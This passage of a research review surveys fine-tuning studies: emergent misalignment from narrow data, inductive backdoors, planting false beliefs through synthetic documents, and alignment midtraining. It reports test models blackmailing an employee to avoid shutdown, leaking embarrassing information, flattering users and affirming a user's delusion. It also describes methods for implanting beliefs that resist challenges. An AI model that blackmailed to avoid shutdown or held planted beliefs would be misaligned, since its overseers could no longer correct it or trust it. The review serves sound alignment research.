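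Answers to questionnaires may also fail to predict decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions. The models agreed more with left-wing politicians. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were centrist and varied with the language of the question. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

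The compass result is therefore evidence, at most, that the tuned model's stated commitments changed. Testing its implied commitments would mean giving it a decision to make, such as whether a town council should be able to fine a noisy household without hearing its side.

### The same facts in a different tone

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety and tuned GPT-4.1 on them. They tuned a second copy on the same answers rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, which kept the facts but described food in terms of purity and contamination. They tuned a third copy on pseudoscientific answers.

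Another model scored each copy's replies on unrelated subjects for how credulous or wellness-minded they were. The table gives the untuned model's score and the change after each kind of training.

| Subject of the question | Untuned score | Accurate, plain tone | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
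| Religion | 0.16 | −0.11 | +0.49 | +0.82 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The wellness tone changed answers about hiring and the weather, though the training text was all accurate advice about food. But the tone also raised the score on the control questions by 0.27, so part of the change may be the judge reacting to the tone. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a similar bias in AI judges, which marked down swearing even when told to rate only the content.

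A test with deluded users is more convincing. The untuned model scored 0.74 for pushing back against dangerous delusions, and the model trained on the wellness tone scored 0.58. When a user blamed a new 5G phone tower for intrusive thoughts, the untuned model corrected the misconception, but the tuned one said it was understandable to want "decisive action", which differs in substance as well as tone.

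Graham and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a position but making the style more ordinary. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on right-wing or left-wing answers about economics, written in academic prose, and the copies' views on subjects such as criminal justice moved in the same direction. The views moved less when the same answers were written in a chatbot's usual tone. A style that differs from the chatbot's own seems to help a position spread to other subjects.

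### A nineteenth-century model from a list of birds

*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025), describes an experiment whose training text conveyed little besides a style. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, going through the set three times. In each example, the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name no longer in use, such as "Great-footed hawk", Audubon's name for the peregrine falcon.

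The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century when asked about other subjects. For example, it replied that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

These two answers don't fit the same year. The country had 38 states between 1876 and 1889, but the telegraph was new in the 1840s, when there were at most 30. Betley and colleagues allow for this by using "persona" here to mean a set of behaviours and characters that may share only the assumption that it is the nineteenth century.

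They found similar effects with other narrow data. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general became stronger, but features for Israeli food did not. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and repeated some of the experiments on open models.

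The dishes experiment is the closest parallel to fine-tuning on a philosophical school's writings, because the model acquired a contested position that no training example stated. The religious-habits adapters were modelled on the bird experiment. They were trained on descriptions of how a believer lived, and they made the model answer as a believer.

### Why the model didn't make an exception for birds

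Betley and colleagues explain the result by comparing three possible outcomes. The model could have remained the ordinary modern assistant (A), adopted a nineteenth-century persona on every subject (C), or used old names for birds and otherwise behaved normally (E).

The training data rules out A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modern assistant gives an outdated bird name one time in 100 and a nineteenth-century speaker does so half the time. The chance of 208 outdated names in a row is then about 1 in 10⁴¹⁶ for the modern assistant (A) and 1 in 10⁶³ for the nineteenth-century speaker (C).

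But the data can't distinguish C from E, because both use old names whenever someone asks about birds. In Bayesian terms, where D is the training data,

P(C | D) / P(E | D) = [ P(D | C) / P(D | E) ] × [ P(C) / P(E) ].

The first ratio on the right is 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged, however many bird names the model sees. The outcome depends on which of the two was more probable for the model before training.

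Betley and colleagues suggest that C was more probable because it is simpler for the model. They cite an experiment in which Turner and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice. To fit the training data equally well, a model that gave bad advice only about medicine needed larger weight changes than one that behaved badly in general.

They also suggest a reason why C might be simpler. During pre-training, GPT-4.1 read many texts by and about people of the nineteenth century, but none by someone who belongs to that century only when naming birds. It could therefore already write as a nineteenth-century person, and a short LoRA run on 208 examples can strengthen an existing ability more easily than it can build a new one.

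They call this explanation speculative and after the fact, and they doubt that a general theory could predict such results. A reader of their post proposed a slightly different account, in which training strengthens the old persona and builds the exception at the same time. Researchers would then mainly notice the persona because its effects are easier to see.

Another reader proposed a test: mix in modern answers to many other questions. Each of these answers is more probable under E than under C, so enough of them should shift the odds towards the exception.

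This kind of mixing seems to weaken a shift without removing it. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-wing model kept about half of its shift, and the right-wing model kept a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas. The mixture in the Trump experiment was a weaker test because the unaltered half was also about evolution. It showed that the writer sometimes used another style, but gave no sign that Trump's style was limited to one subject.

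### How strongly a persona spreads

A later result gives the explanation some quantitative support. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five chatbots to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often they did the same in others. The two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject),

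where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each pair of subjects, α and β were much the same across models. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, which are invented values, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions gives them to 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rises to 90 per cent, the other rises to 61 per cent.

Changing the learning rate or the size of the LoRA adapter mostly moved a model along this line. It didn't let the model learn the behaviour thoroughly in one subject without spreading it to others. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers but made little difference to flattery. If a school's style worked like these personas, a model that had learned it more thoroughly would also show more of whatever comes with it, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't study styles of that kind.

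The instruction a model is trained under also affects how far a trained behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 opening instructions, then measured how far the behaviour spread to other instructions. It spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant" but often did not spread after training under more unusual instructions. The more an instruction changed the model's internal state from its default, the less the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

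This suggests that training a model to give Scholastic answers as its own, as with Leyva's adapter, should affect its other answers more than training it on the same text under the instruction "You are Thomas Aquinas".

### When a style should bring its doctrine

If Betley and colleagues are right, fine-tuning a model on a style should make it adopt a doctrine when the model knows a kind of writer who uses that style and most such writers hold the doctrine. Trump's style meets both conditions unusually well because it identifies one man whose politics are famous.

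In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested training text that is only loosely linked to political positions. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, the political answers of both copies changed in similar ways, and the changes were not consistently conservative or liberal. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, and both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the untuned model nearly always gave 9. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain its rating of 1, it once replied that the rating should have been 9.

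Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the untuned model avoids doing, or may have become less coherent. A favourite team is also a poor clue to a person's politics, since Atlanta's teams have many liberal fans.

A style can also suggest a person with mixed views. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. The model became more right-wing on some subjects and more left-wing on others, including the environment. They attribute this to such a character having no clear politics.

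If this explanation is right, a model fine-tuned on the Scholastics should adopt only some of their doctrines. Nearly everyone who wrote in the manner of the *Summa* believed in God and the immortality of the soul, so the style alone might lead the model to those beliefs. The style shouldn't lead it to a view on whether universals such as "humanity" exist apart from individual humans, because Aquinas and William of Ockham disagreed about that in the same style. Even a shared doctrine may appear only some of the time. In the astronomy experiment, the old explanatory frame led to the claim that the Earth stands still about as often after tuning as before.

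The Stoics are a poorer candidate because most English readers know them through translators. George Long's Marcus Aurelius and H. A. J. Munro's Lucretius both appeared in the 1860s in similar Victorian prose, though Lucretius was an Epicurean and rejected much of what Marcus believed. "Thou" and talk of providence may suggest a devout Victorian to a language model more strongly than a Stoic. Pity would make a good test because Christian moralists praise it, while Seneca considered it a weakness but still told his readers to help people in distress. An experimenter could ask the fine-tuned model in modern English whether a good doctor should feel sorry for her patients. Its answer would be yes if it had inferred a devout Victorian from the prose, and that she should help them without pity if it had inferred a Stoic.

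## Models trained on documents written to plant a claim

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. They use the method to give test models false beliefs, and they have tested the depth of those beliefs more thoroughly than anyone has tested a model tuned on a philosopher. Their results show which properties of a corpus change a model's positions, and a school's writings have only some of those properties.

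### How the method works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Meta's chatbot Llama 3.3 70B, usually one per copy of the model. One claim, which Kassem and colleagues also used, was that bakers make cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

Planting each claim began with a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and its consequences. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. Its description included an invented discoverer, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose forecasts had improved.

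A language model then listed kinds of document in which the claim might come up, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It planned, wrote and revised specific documents of each kind. This produced about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture.

The researchers also put a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the marker. The model could then learn to expect the claim after the marker rather than everywhere. Without the marker and the web pages, tuned models sometimes brought up the claim when answering largely unrelated questions.

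Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that need less computation. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each claim, and the researchers put the most effective one in the model's prompt. In the second, they used AlphaEdit to change the model's weights directly, replacing one association, such as that between cakes and 350°F, with another.

### Three tests of depth

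Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used the planted claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim as true.

The first test used tasks that depend on the claim without stating it. For the cake claim, the model wrote code for a smart oven, described safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The trained models used most of the planted claims in all these tasks. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. Direct editing did poorly, often planting one consequence of a claim without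 the rest.

Prompted models did about as well as trained ones on this test, except on the most blatant falsehoods. A chatbot told to reason as a Stoic may likewise apply Stoic doctrine correctly to a new case, so correct application is not enough to show that a model fine-tuned on Stoic writings has adopted Stoic positions and is not just playing a role.

The difference between the trained and prompted models appeared when they were challenged. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but one planted claim was that they had passed it by 52 to 48 per cent. The researchers told the models they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The trained model still repeated the false result, while the prompted model gave the real one. In debates with a second model, the trained models often argued back,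 citing details from the invented background.

Extra reasoning made little difference either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

New evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned an article with the true account, the trained models often gave up the planted claim. But the untuned model gave up a true claim about as often when the search returned a false article. Both results probably reflect how much models rely on search results.

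Slocum and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate some changes, because they discarded answers that did not clearly fit either version of a claim. Under the same scoring, the geocentric share in De Bernardis's astronomy experiment would have risen from 28 to 85 per cent instead of from 8 to 16 per cent.

### Which claims failed to take hold

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the planted claims, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though those models gave up the claims when challenged, so the result of an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence that a model has taken in a claim.

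They built a stricter probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false claims and 20 true ones that they had planted in the model, plus 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They included true planted claims so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from machine-written documents.

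| Kind of claim | Example | After challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all the false claims |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected the false claims |
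| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way | Detected the false claims |

Training clearly failed to make models believe blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing the law, it identified the law as the mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that planted beliefs raise the same doubts as any others, since a model may be playing a role or may hold the claim only in some contexts.

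A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the planted claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the strict probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, so it may have detected the documents' excited tone.

### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of a document matter by starting with poor ones, which contradicted the description of the invented world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the description or more direct about the claim brought large improvements. Making them more realistic helped much less.

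The researchers found no measurable difference in how well models adopted claims attributed to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some results, though it also made the documents more generic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that a model can learn to favor claims from a reliable source, but their training data showed which marker came before true statements.

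Some documents opened with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. These warnings reduced belief in blatant falsehoods but hardly affected belief in less blatant ones, although the untuned model could recognise the warnings when asked.

Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. In one version, the researchers trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. After they removed the instruction, the model no longer endorsed any of the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

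Paraphrases of a single description were about as good as varied documents at getting the model to state the claim, but much worse at getting it to use the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions. The planted claims usually began to show after 1 to 5 million tokens of training text, and the blatantly false ones needed more.

How plausible a claim was to the model before fine-tuning also affected the outcome. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the untuned model assigned to the false answer on a multiple-choice question, which explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

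Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports a different problem in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Its models could recall a planted claim when asked but did not act on it in the tests that mattered. The team got better results by writing documents closer to the test. For example, a model that has to rewrite a program is more likely to use a claim about European regulators if the documents discuss regulators' views on rewriting programs.

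That remedy suits a company building a test model, but it would spoil an experiment on philosophy. If the corpus already applies Stoicism to lost promotions, a Stoic answer about a lost promotion is no longer evidence that the model has adopted an implied commitment.

The Apollo team also removed the marker and sometimes the web pages, so that the claim would come up more often. This lowered some of its models' scores on general ability tests, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into nonsense in 2 to 10 per cent of its answers. Machine-written text is also repetitive. At one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the team's documents.

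### Planting a claim through the prompt

Training a new model for each claim is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on about 10,000 false claims, placing each tagged claim before documents written as if it were true. They then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on.

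An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the claim and did not mention the tags or the prompt. On simple questions, the untuned Qwen3-8B gave such answers 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The untuned model often went along with a claim too, but it nearly always said where the claim came from. The trained model presented the claim as its own knowledge and sometimes invented authorities for it.

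The model's beliefs were shallower than those from training on one claim at a time. It gave up the claim more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to further reduce how often it mentioned the prompt, but this rewarded the model for the same behaviour that their main measure counts, so they trust the resulting scores less.

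Models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called "orrenite", but the model that was given its claims in the prompt mostly did not get worse.

A model that asserts whatever appears between two tags has no settled position, because it would assert the opposite just as readily in the next conversation. It can still pass several tests for holding a position.

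### Documents that explain values

All these claims concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test values. Describing a world in which a value claim is true is harder than describing one in which bakers use hotter ovens. A model trained on documents about a society where nobody minds losing money can learn that these people hold this opinion without adopting it.

AI companies have mostly written documents about the model itself instead, describing its values and the reasons for them. The first stage of this training is often called midtraining because it comes between pre-training and training on conversations.

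Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and explain their decisions. They then tested the models in a fictional office where the models were about to be shut down and had found e-mails about an employee's affair. The training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents weren't about blackmail.

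Including ethical reasons in the training examples seemed to matter more than showing correct behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. With similar examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set, in which the AI gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

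Training on documents taught models the constitution's content better than training on conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so even documents that name the model as the holder of a value can leave it reporting the value as someone else's. A Stoic treatise never mentions the model, so training on one would probably leave a larger gap between the views the model can describe and the views it reports as its own.

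Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar gap between words and behaviour. The team's early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the intended values before they reliably showed them in conversation. Documents that explained how to trade the values off and when not to follow them worked better than documents based on a short list, though the team did not isolate this factor. The team suspects that when every example in a corpus calls for a trait, the model learns to show it everywhere. A model trained only on Stoic consolations might then console users who had asked for something else.

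### When a model endorses one rule and follows another

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the link between endorsement and choice directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns voyages to ships' crews. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year and never mentions price. Another set described AIs that choose crews to maximise profit.

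Baines and colleagues trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, each on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets of documents. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice of crew. On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The documents had changed what the models learned from the same examples. Li and colleagues had earlier shown this effect, which they call model spec midtraining.

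The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the charter. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The examples help explain this result. The profit motive fits all 8,192 of them, but the charter fits only 8,028, so a model judging from the examples alone should conclude that the AI wants profit. Still, the documents contained thousands of times as much text as the 164 examples that don't fit the charter, and did not outweigh them.

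Models also learned rules unevenly from documents alone. In another version, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM followed those two in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for a control model trained on unrelated documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. Most conditions had a single training run, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

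### Separating values from subject matter

A change after this kind of training may come from the documents' subject rather than their message. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

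On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of good behaviour more prominent without teaching the model which side to take. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on Stoic writings could make it readier to discuss virtue without making it agree with the Stoics.

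Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found a way to subtract the effects of form. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution. It wrote another 18,000 in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work, which contained no values. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a LoRA adapter on each set, starting from the same random values, and took the difference,

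ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K,

where C marks the constitution and K the control. Whatever both corpora taught, such as a story's style or a conversation's format, should largely cancel.

In small models, mainly the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this difference reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations. It also almost eliminated a tendency to leak embarrassing information in an office scenario like Anthropic's. An instruction summarising the constitution did little in the conversations. Adding a simple internal signal for refusing harmful requests also helped in the conversations, so some of the improvement there may have come from general caution. The difference did better than that signal in the office scenario, and this advantage is more likely to reflect the content of the constitution.

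The same subtraction would suit the Stoics, with Victorian translations of Lucretius and other ancient authors outside the school as the control corpus.

### How a school's own books differ

Consistency did the most to help Slocum and colleagues' documents plant a claim, but members of a real school disagree. The early Stoic Aristo denied that any indifferent thing is preferable to another, and ancient sources report that the later Stoic Panaetius thought virtue needed health and some money to make a life happy. A model tuned on all Stoic writings should adopt the doctrines the Stoics shared more firmly than those they disputed. For example, it should give a clearer answer on whether anger is useful than on whether a virtuous man can be happy in poverty.

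Philosophers also quote their opponents, sometimes with approval. Seneca ends many of his early letters with a maxim from Epicurus. A label such as "objection" may not stop a model from absorbing what follows, since the warnings did little in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. Baines and colleagues also cite work by Mayne and colleagues on models that fail to learn the negations in their training text. The warnings protected the model only against claims it already treated as absurd, so a model tuned on Aquinas should absorb the objections that modern readers find plausible more readily than the ones they find strange.

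Synthetic documents take one view throughout, but real authors sometimes change their minds. Augustine taught early on that a person's first step towards faith is their own doing, and later decided that it is a gift from God. At the end of his life he wrote the *Retractations* to correct his earlier books. Fine-tuning on all of Augustine would probably favour the view that fills the most pages, as it did with Dennett. The *Confessions* poses a further problem because it tells of a man who resists a belief and then accepts it. Google DeepMind found too many similar stories among its documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and is then won over, and removed them because it thought they sent a muddled signal.

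A small corpus also limits what a model can learn. The *Meditations* is about 60,000 tokens long in English, far below the 1 to 5 million at which planted claims began to appear. Training on the book 50 times would reach that range but add no variety, since the text is all one man's notes to himself. By analogy with the paraphrased descriptions, such a model should state Marcus's doctrines when asked but seldom apply them to a trader's fraud or a friend's job offer. Seneca's works might do better because they include letters, essays, consolations and tragedies. The fame of either author should make no difference.

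If doctrines behave like planted facts, those to which the untuned model assigns the lowest probability should be the last to take hold and the first to give way when a user argues back. Stoicism contains advice that chatbots already give, such as not worrying about what one can't control, and claims that most people reject, such as that torture does no harm to a good person. A model tuned on Stoic books could therefore adopt the advice about worry and still say that torture harms a good person. An experimenter could test this by using the untuned model to score prepared answers on 20 Stoic doctrines before tuning it on the books.

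## Training on a moral theory's verdicts instead of its books

A school's books mix its conclusions with objections, quotations and period style, and a model trained on the books learns all of these together. Some researchers instead train a model directly on conclusions, such as a theory's verdicts on dilemmas, numerical ratings of values, a single philosophical claim, or a list of rules written as a religious creed.

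### Rewarding a theory's verdicts

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model to choose as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. A utilitarian judges an act by how much good it produces, a deontologist by whether it respects duties and prohibitions, and a virtue ethicist by what it shows about the agent's character.

An and Du took 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, each with two possible actions on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under each of three moral theories and picked an action. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian verdict was to kill him, and the verdict under the other two theories was not to. An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the three verdicts differed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

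Training used reinforcement learning, as in Hwang's work on the imitation of Christ, but a simple program, not another model, scored the answers. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each dilemma. An answer earned 3 points for the theory's verdict, lost 1 for the other verdict and 3 for no clear verdict. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the four and lowered the probability of the rest. If the answers score 4.2, 3.3, −0.4 and −1.0, the average is about 1.5, so the first two become more probable.

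An answer with the wrong verdict earned at most 1 point, however many keywords it used, so the model could not succeed through vocabulary alone. But keywords did earn points, so reasoning that sounds utilitarian after this training is no evidence that the model reasons as a utilitarian.

The test prompts did not mention any theory. The table gives the best scores during training.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
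|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Rewarded for utilitarian verdicts | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Rewarded for deontological verdicts | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Rewarding virtue-ethical verdicts only lowered the virtue score, so the best score in that run was the one it started with.

### What the scores measure

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96 per cent of the time. An and Du first calculate s, the share of dilemmas in which the model picks a theory's action. They then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

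score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ),

where the sum runs over the three theories and τ is a constant. A small τ exaggerates differences. With τ = 0.1, a model that picks the utilitarian action in 60 per cent of dilemmas and each other theory's action in 50 per cent has a utilitarian score of 0.58.

The published scores imply that τ is below about 0.24, because two shares cannot differ by more than 1. The deontological model therefore picked its own theory's action at most about 21 percentage points more often than the utilitarian one. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined, and An and Du chose that peak using the same 50 dilemmas on which they report it, which inflates the result. The utilitarian model peaked at the last step.

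The order of the options may have helped both models. Over all 680 dilemmas, the deontological verdict was the first option 74.7 per cent of the time, and the utilitarian verdict 58.5 per cent. The theories agree on 509 dilemmas, so that gap of about 110 must come from the 171 on which they disagree, and the utilitarian verdict was the second option in at least 64 per cent of those. If the options always appeared in the same order, a model that had learned to pick the second one would look largely utilitarian. In the printed examples, the second option is also the more drastic act, such as killing the soldier or helping a dying mother end her life. Showing every test dilemma in both orders would rule out the shortcut of picking by position, and adding dilemmas in which the drastic act does less good would rule out that of picking the drastic act.

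### Why virtue ethics did not rise

An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics, perhaps because of its pre-training data, and so had little room to improve. But a score of 0.586 is far below 0.964. Part of the reason may be the theory itself, since virtue ethics has long been criticised for giving too little guidance about what to do. A model can predict many utilitarian verdicts from the rule "save the most lives" and many deontological ones from "never kill". To predict the virtue verdict, it has to work out whether courage, mercy or loyalty matters most in the case, and 119 examples may be too few to learn that.

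Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar starting preference in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started from a version of Mistral 7B without safety training, which avoids a complication because ordinary assistant training can itself shift a model's moral reasoning. They gave a larger model a statement of one moral theory and had it rewrite replies to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. They then trained Mistral on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Since every theory advises against helping the robber, the versions could differ mainly in how they refused and the reasons they gave.

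Del Pinal and colleagues then asked each version whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as one about always following moral rules even when this causes more harm. The consequentialist version agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones than the starting model did, and the Kantian version moved the opposite way. This happened even when the harmful requests in training were all of one kind, such as harassment. The virtue version changed little because the starting model already agreed with statements about developing honesty, courage and compassion. Such statements are hard to reject under any moral theory, so agreeing with them is weak evidence that a model has adopted virtue ethics.

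### Does choosing the verdict mean holding the theory?

An and Du tested the models' choices but did not ask the models to evaluate utilitarianism. Del Pinal and colleagues asked about the theories but did not test choices on which the theories conflict. A model could pass either test without holding the theory.

A better test would change the facts of a dilemma. If the war will end tomorrow, killing the wounded soldier saves nobody, so a utilitarian should now spare him. A model that had learned only which kind of act to pick would still choose to kill him. For the deontological model, the test would raise the number of lives that killing him would save and check whether the model still refused. Utilitarians also have views on matters that do not look like dilemmas. A model that had adopted utilitarianism should have reservations when a user asks for help planning a very expensive holiday,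 because the money could do more good elsewhere.

Training on arguments may not produce a settled view either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracted 185 conflicts of duty from four classic books, and a logic program kept the 156 in which each duty could be fulfilled but no act could fulfil both. The training set paired each dilemma with five theories, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, so a model trained on it practised arguing the same case from all five. According to the paper's subtitle, such training makes models "decisive but pliable". Practice at defending every theory doesn't train a model to prefer one when a user pushes back.

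### Training on ratings of values

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on single-digit answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values, such as "I believe that open and honest communication is key to building trust", and had a model rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated it. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to give that value's statements low ratings and to rate everything else as before. As a control, they trained another copy on the model's original ratings, so the two copies' training data differed only in the ratings for the target value.

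After this training, ratings of the target value on statements left out of training fell by an average of 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 for Qwen3 8B and 1.9 for Falcon3 7B. Other ratings moved by about 0.2 points or less.

They then tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who had recently got out of debt refused to lend a friend a large sum. A person who cares a lot about financial security would side with the poster, and a person who doesn't would be more likely to blame them. GPT-4o labelled the posts with the value at stake and the verdict that strong or weak commitment to it would suggest. The table gives the shift towards the expected verdict, in percentage points, for the values with the most posts.

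| Value that training lowered | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 5.3 | 34.4 | −6.4 |
| Justice and equality | 5.2 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Dependability | 5.4 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Freedom of action | 4.6 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Caring | 4.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Tolerance | −2.5 | −4.7 | 3.3 |
| Politeness and respect for elders | −1.5 | −7.2 | 0.4 |
| Average over all values | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

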